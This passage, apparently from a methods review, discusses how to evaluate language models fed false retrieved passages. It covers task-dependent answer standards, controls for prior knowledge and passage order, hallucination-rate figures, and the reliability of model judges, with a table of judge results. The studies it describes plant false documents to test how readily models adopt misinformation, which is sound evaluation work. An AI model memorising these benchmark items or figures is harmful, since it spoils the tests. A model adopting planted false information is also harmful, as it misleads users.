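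The right standard depends on the task, as Sun and colleagues point out, and the wording of the question usually determines which standard applies. For example, the answer to "What does this page give as the minimum wage?" is $11.75, while the answer to "What must the shop pay?" is $14.20.

The two standards also conflict less when the model can write a full sentence. "The page gives $11.75, but the official figure is $14.20" is true and represents the page accurately. If the format allows only one value, researchers should state in the prompt whether the model must answer from the document. They should also report how often replies match the truth and how often they match the document, so that readers can apply either standard.

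### Controls for knowledge, wording and order

Researchers also need to know what the model would have answered without any documents. Yigit-Sert tested only questions that the models could answer on their own, so that study measures how often false passages displace correct answers. Setiawan's models could answer just 12% of the misleading questions without passages, so that study mostly measures how often models adopt false information on questions they could not answer themselves.

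Researchers can report these cases separately if they also ask the model every question without documents. Lai and Huang found that the Verify prompt raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers about older events by 37 percentage points on questions it could answer without documents and by 14 points on the others. They asked each question once without documents, which takes fewer queries but can make a lucky guess look like knowledge. The test can also show how often a model gives the planted value without seeing it in a document. If that value is a popular misconception, some apparent adoptions may come from the model's memory.

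Even without documents, models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. At maximum effort, it still guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's late October figures put this rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

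Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate", but it is not the share of all questions that a model answers falsely. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and half of the rest falsely has a rate of 50%. A model that answers 20% correctly and a quarter of the rest falsely has a rate of 25%. Both give false answers to 20% of all questions. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model would resist a false document, as the contrast between missing and misleading evidence in GRAB-RAG shows.

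True and false passages should be alike in everything except the answer. Otherwise, a model may adopt the false answer because its passage is clearer or better written. Lai and Huang matched their passages for length and style, but the true passages may have supported their answers less clearly than the false ones did.

Yigit-Sert's true and false passages were less well matched. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false ones when prompted for a confident, informative explanation in the style of Wikipedia, while an automatic search found the true ones. Some of the harm the study attributes to false information may therefore have occurred because the false passages were clearer.

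Each pair of documents should also appear in both orders. In *MisleadQA*, for example, the adoption rate was about ten times as high when the false passage came first than when it came second, so the average of 21% describes neither order. CPB includes reversed versions of 10 of its 50 basic scenarios, and Li and colleagues record how often reversing the order changes the number of true or false claims that enter the store. Measuring omission also requires the control proposed earlier, in which an unrelated page replaces the false one.

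### Automatic graders and missing material

Most studies use a program or another model to classify replies, and it may make more errors in some conditions than in others. CPB's text matching counted "20 percent" and "one-fifth" as different answers, but a more flexible version changed adoption rates by at most 3 percentage points and did not change the ranking of the policies. Madiraju's first scoring rule caused a bigger problem. It missed 21.3% of the replies to questions with a usable premise but only 4.0% of those with an inert one, which made the difference between the two conditions look smaller than it was. Researchers should therefore check a sample of replies from each condition, not just a sample of the whole.

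The choice of sample also affects how reliable a grader appears. GPT-5.1 agreed with FutureBench's main grader on 92.0% of 200 replies chosen to represent each outcome, but on 99.4% of a later set of 6,314. The later set may have contained a smaller share of the rarer outcomes, which are often harder to classify.

Missing material is especially difficult for model judges to detect. Madiraju gave four models worked solutions to mathematics problems and asked whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained an invented supporting fact. The table shows how often each judge called a solution invalid.

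| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Qwen2.5 3B's result is uninformative because it answered "valid" to almost everything. Gemma 4 26B did not do this, since it rejected many more solutions with invented facts than intact ones. It was more lenient towards gaps than towards invented facts, the opposite of what Madiraju had expected from judges.

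The judges may have been right to pass these solutions. They had to decide whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step, and a reader can often infer a missing step from the others. If a solution says that Jones has 14 items at $3 each and gives a total of $42, the multiplication is obvious. Madiraju accepts this objection and concludes only that the judges were insensitive to missing steps. Testing whether they also accept invalid reasoning would require solutions with known errors and an instruction to check that every step is present.

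The objection is weaker for missing facts, because nobody can work out a minimum wage of $14.20 from the rule that overtime starts after 40 hours. But the experiment shows why the judge's question matters. A judge asked whether an answer follows from the official record could reasonably pass one that covers only overtime, since everything in it does follow. This is another reason to give judges a list of required facts.
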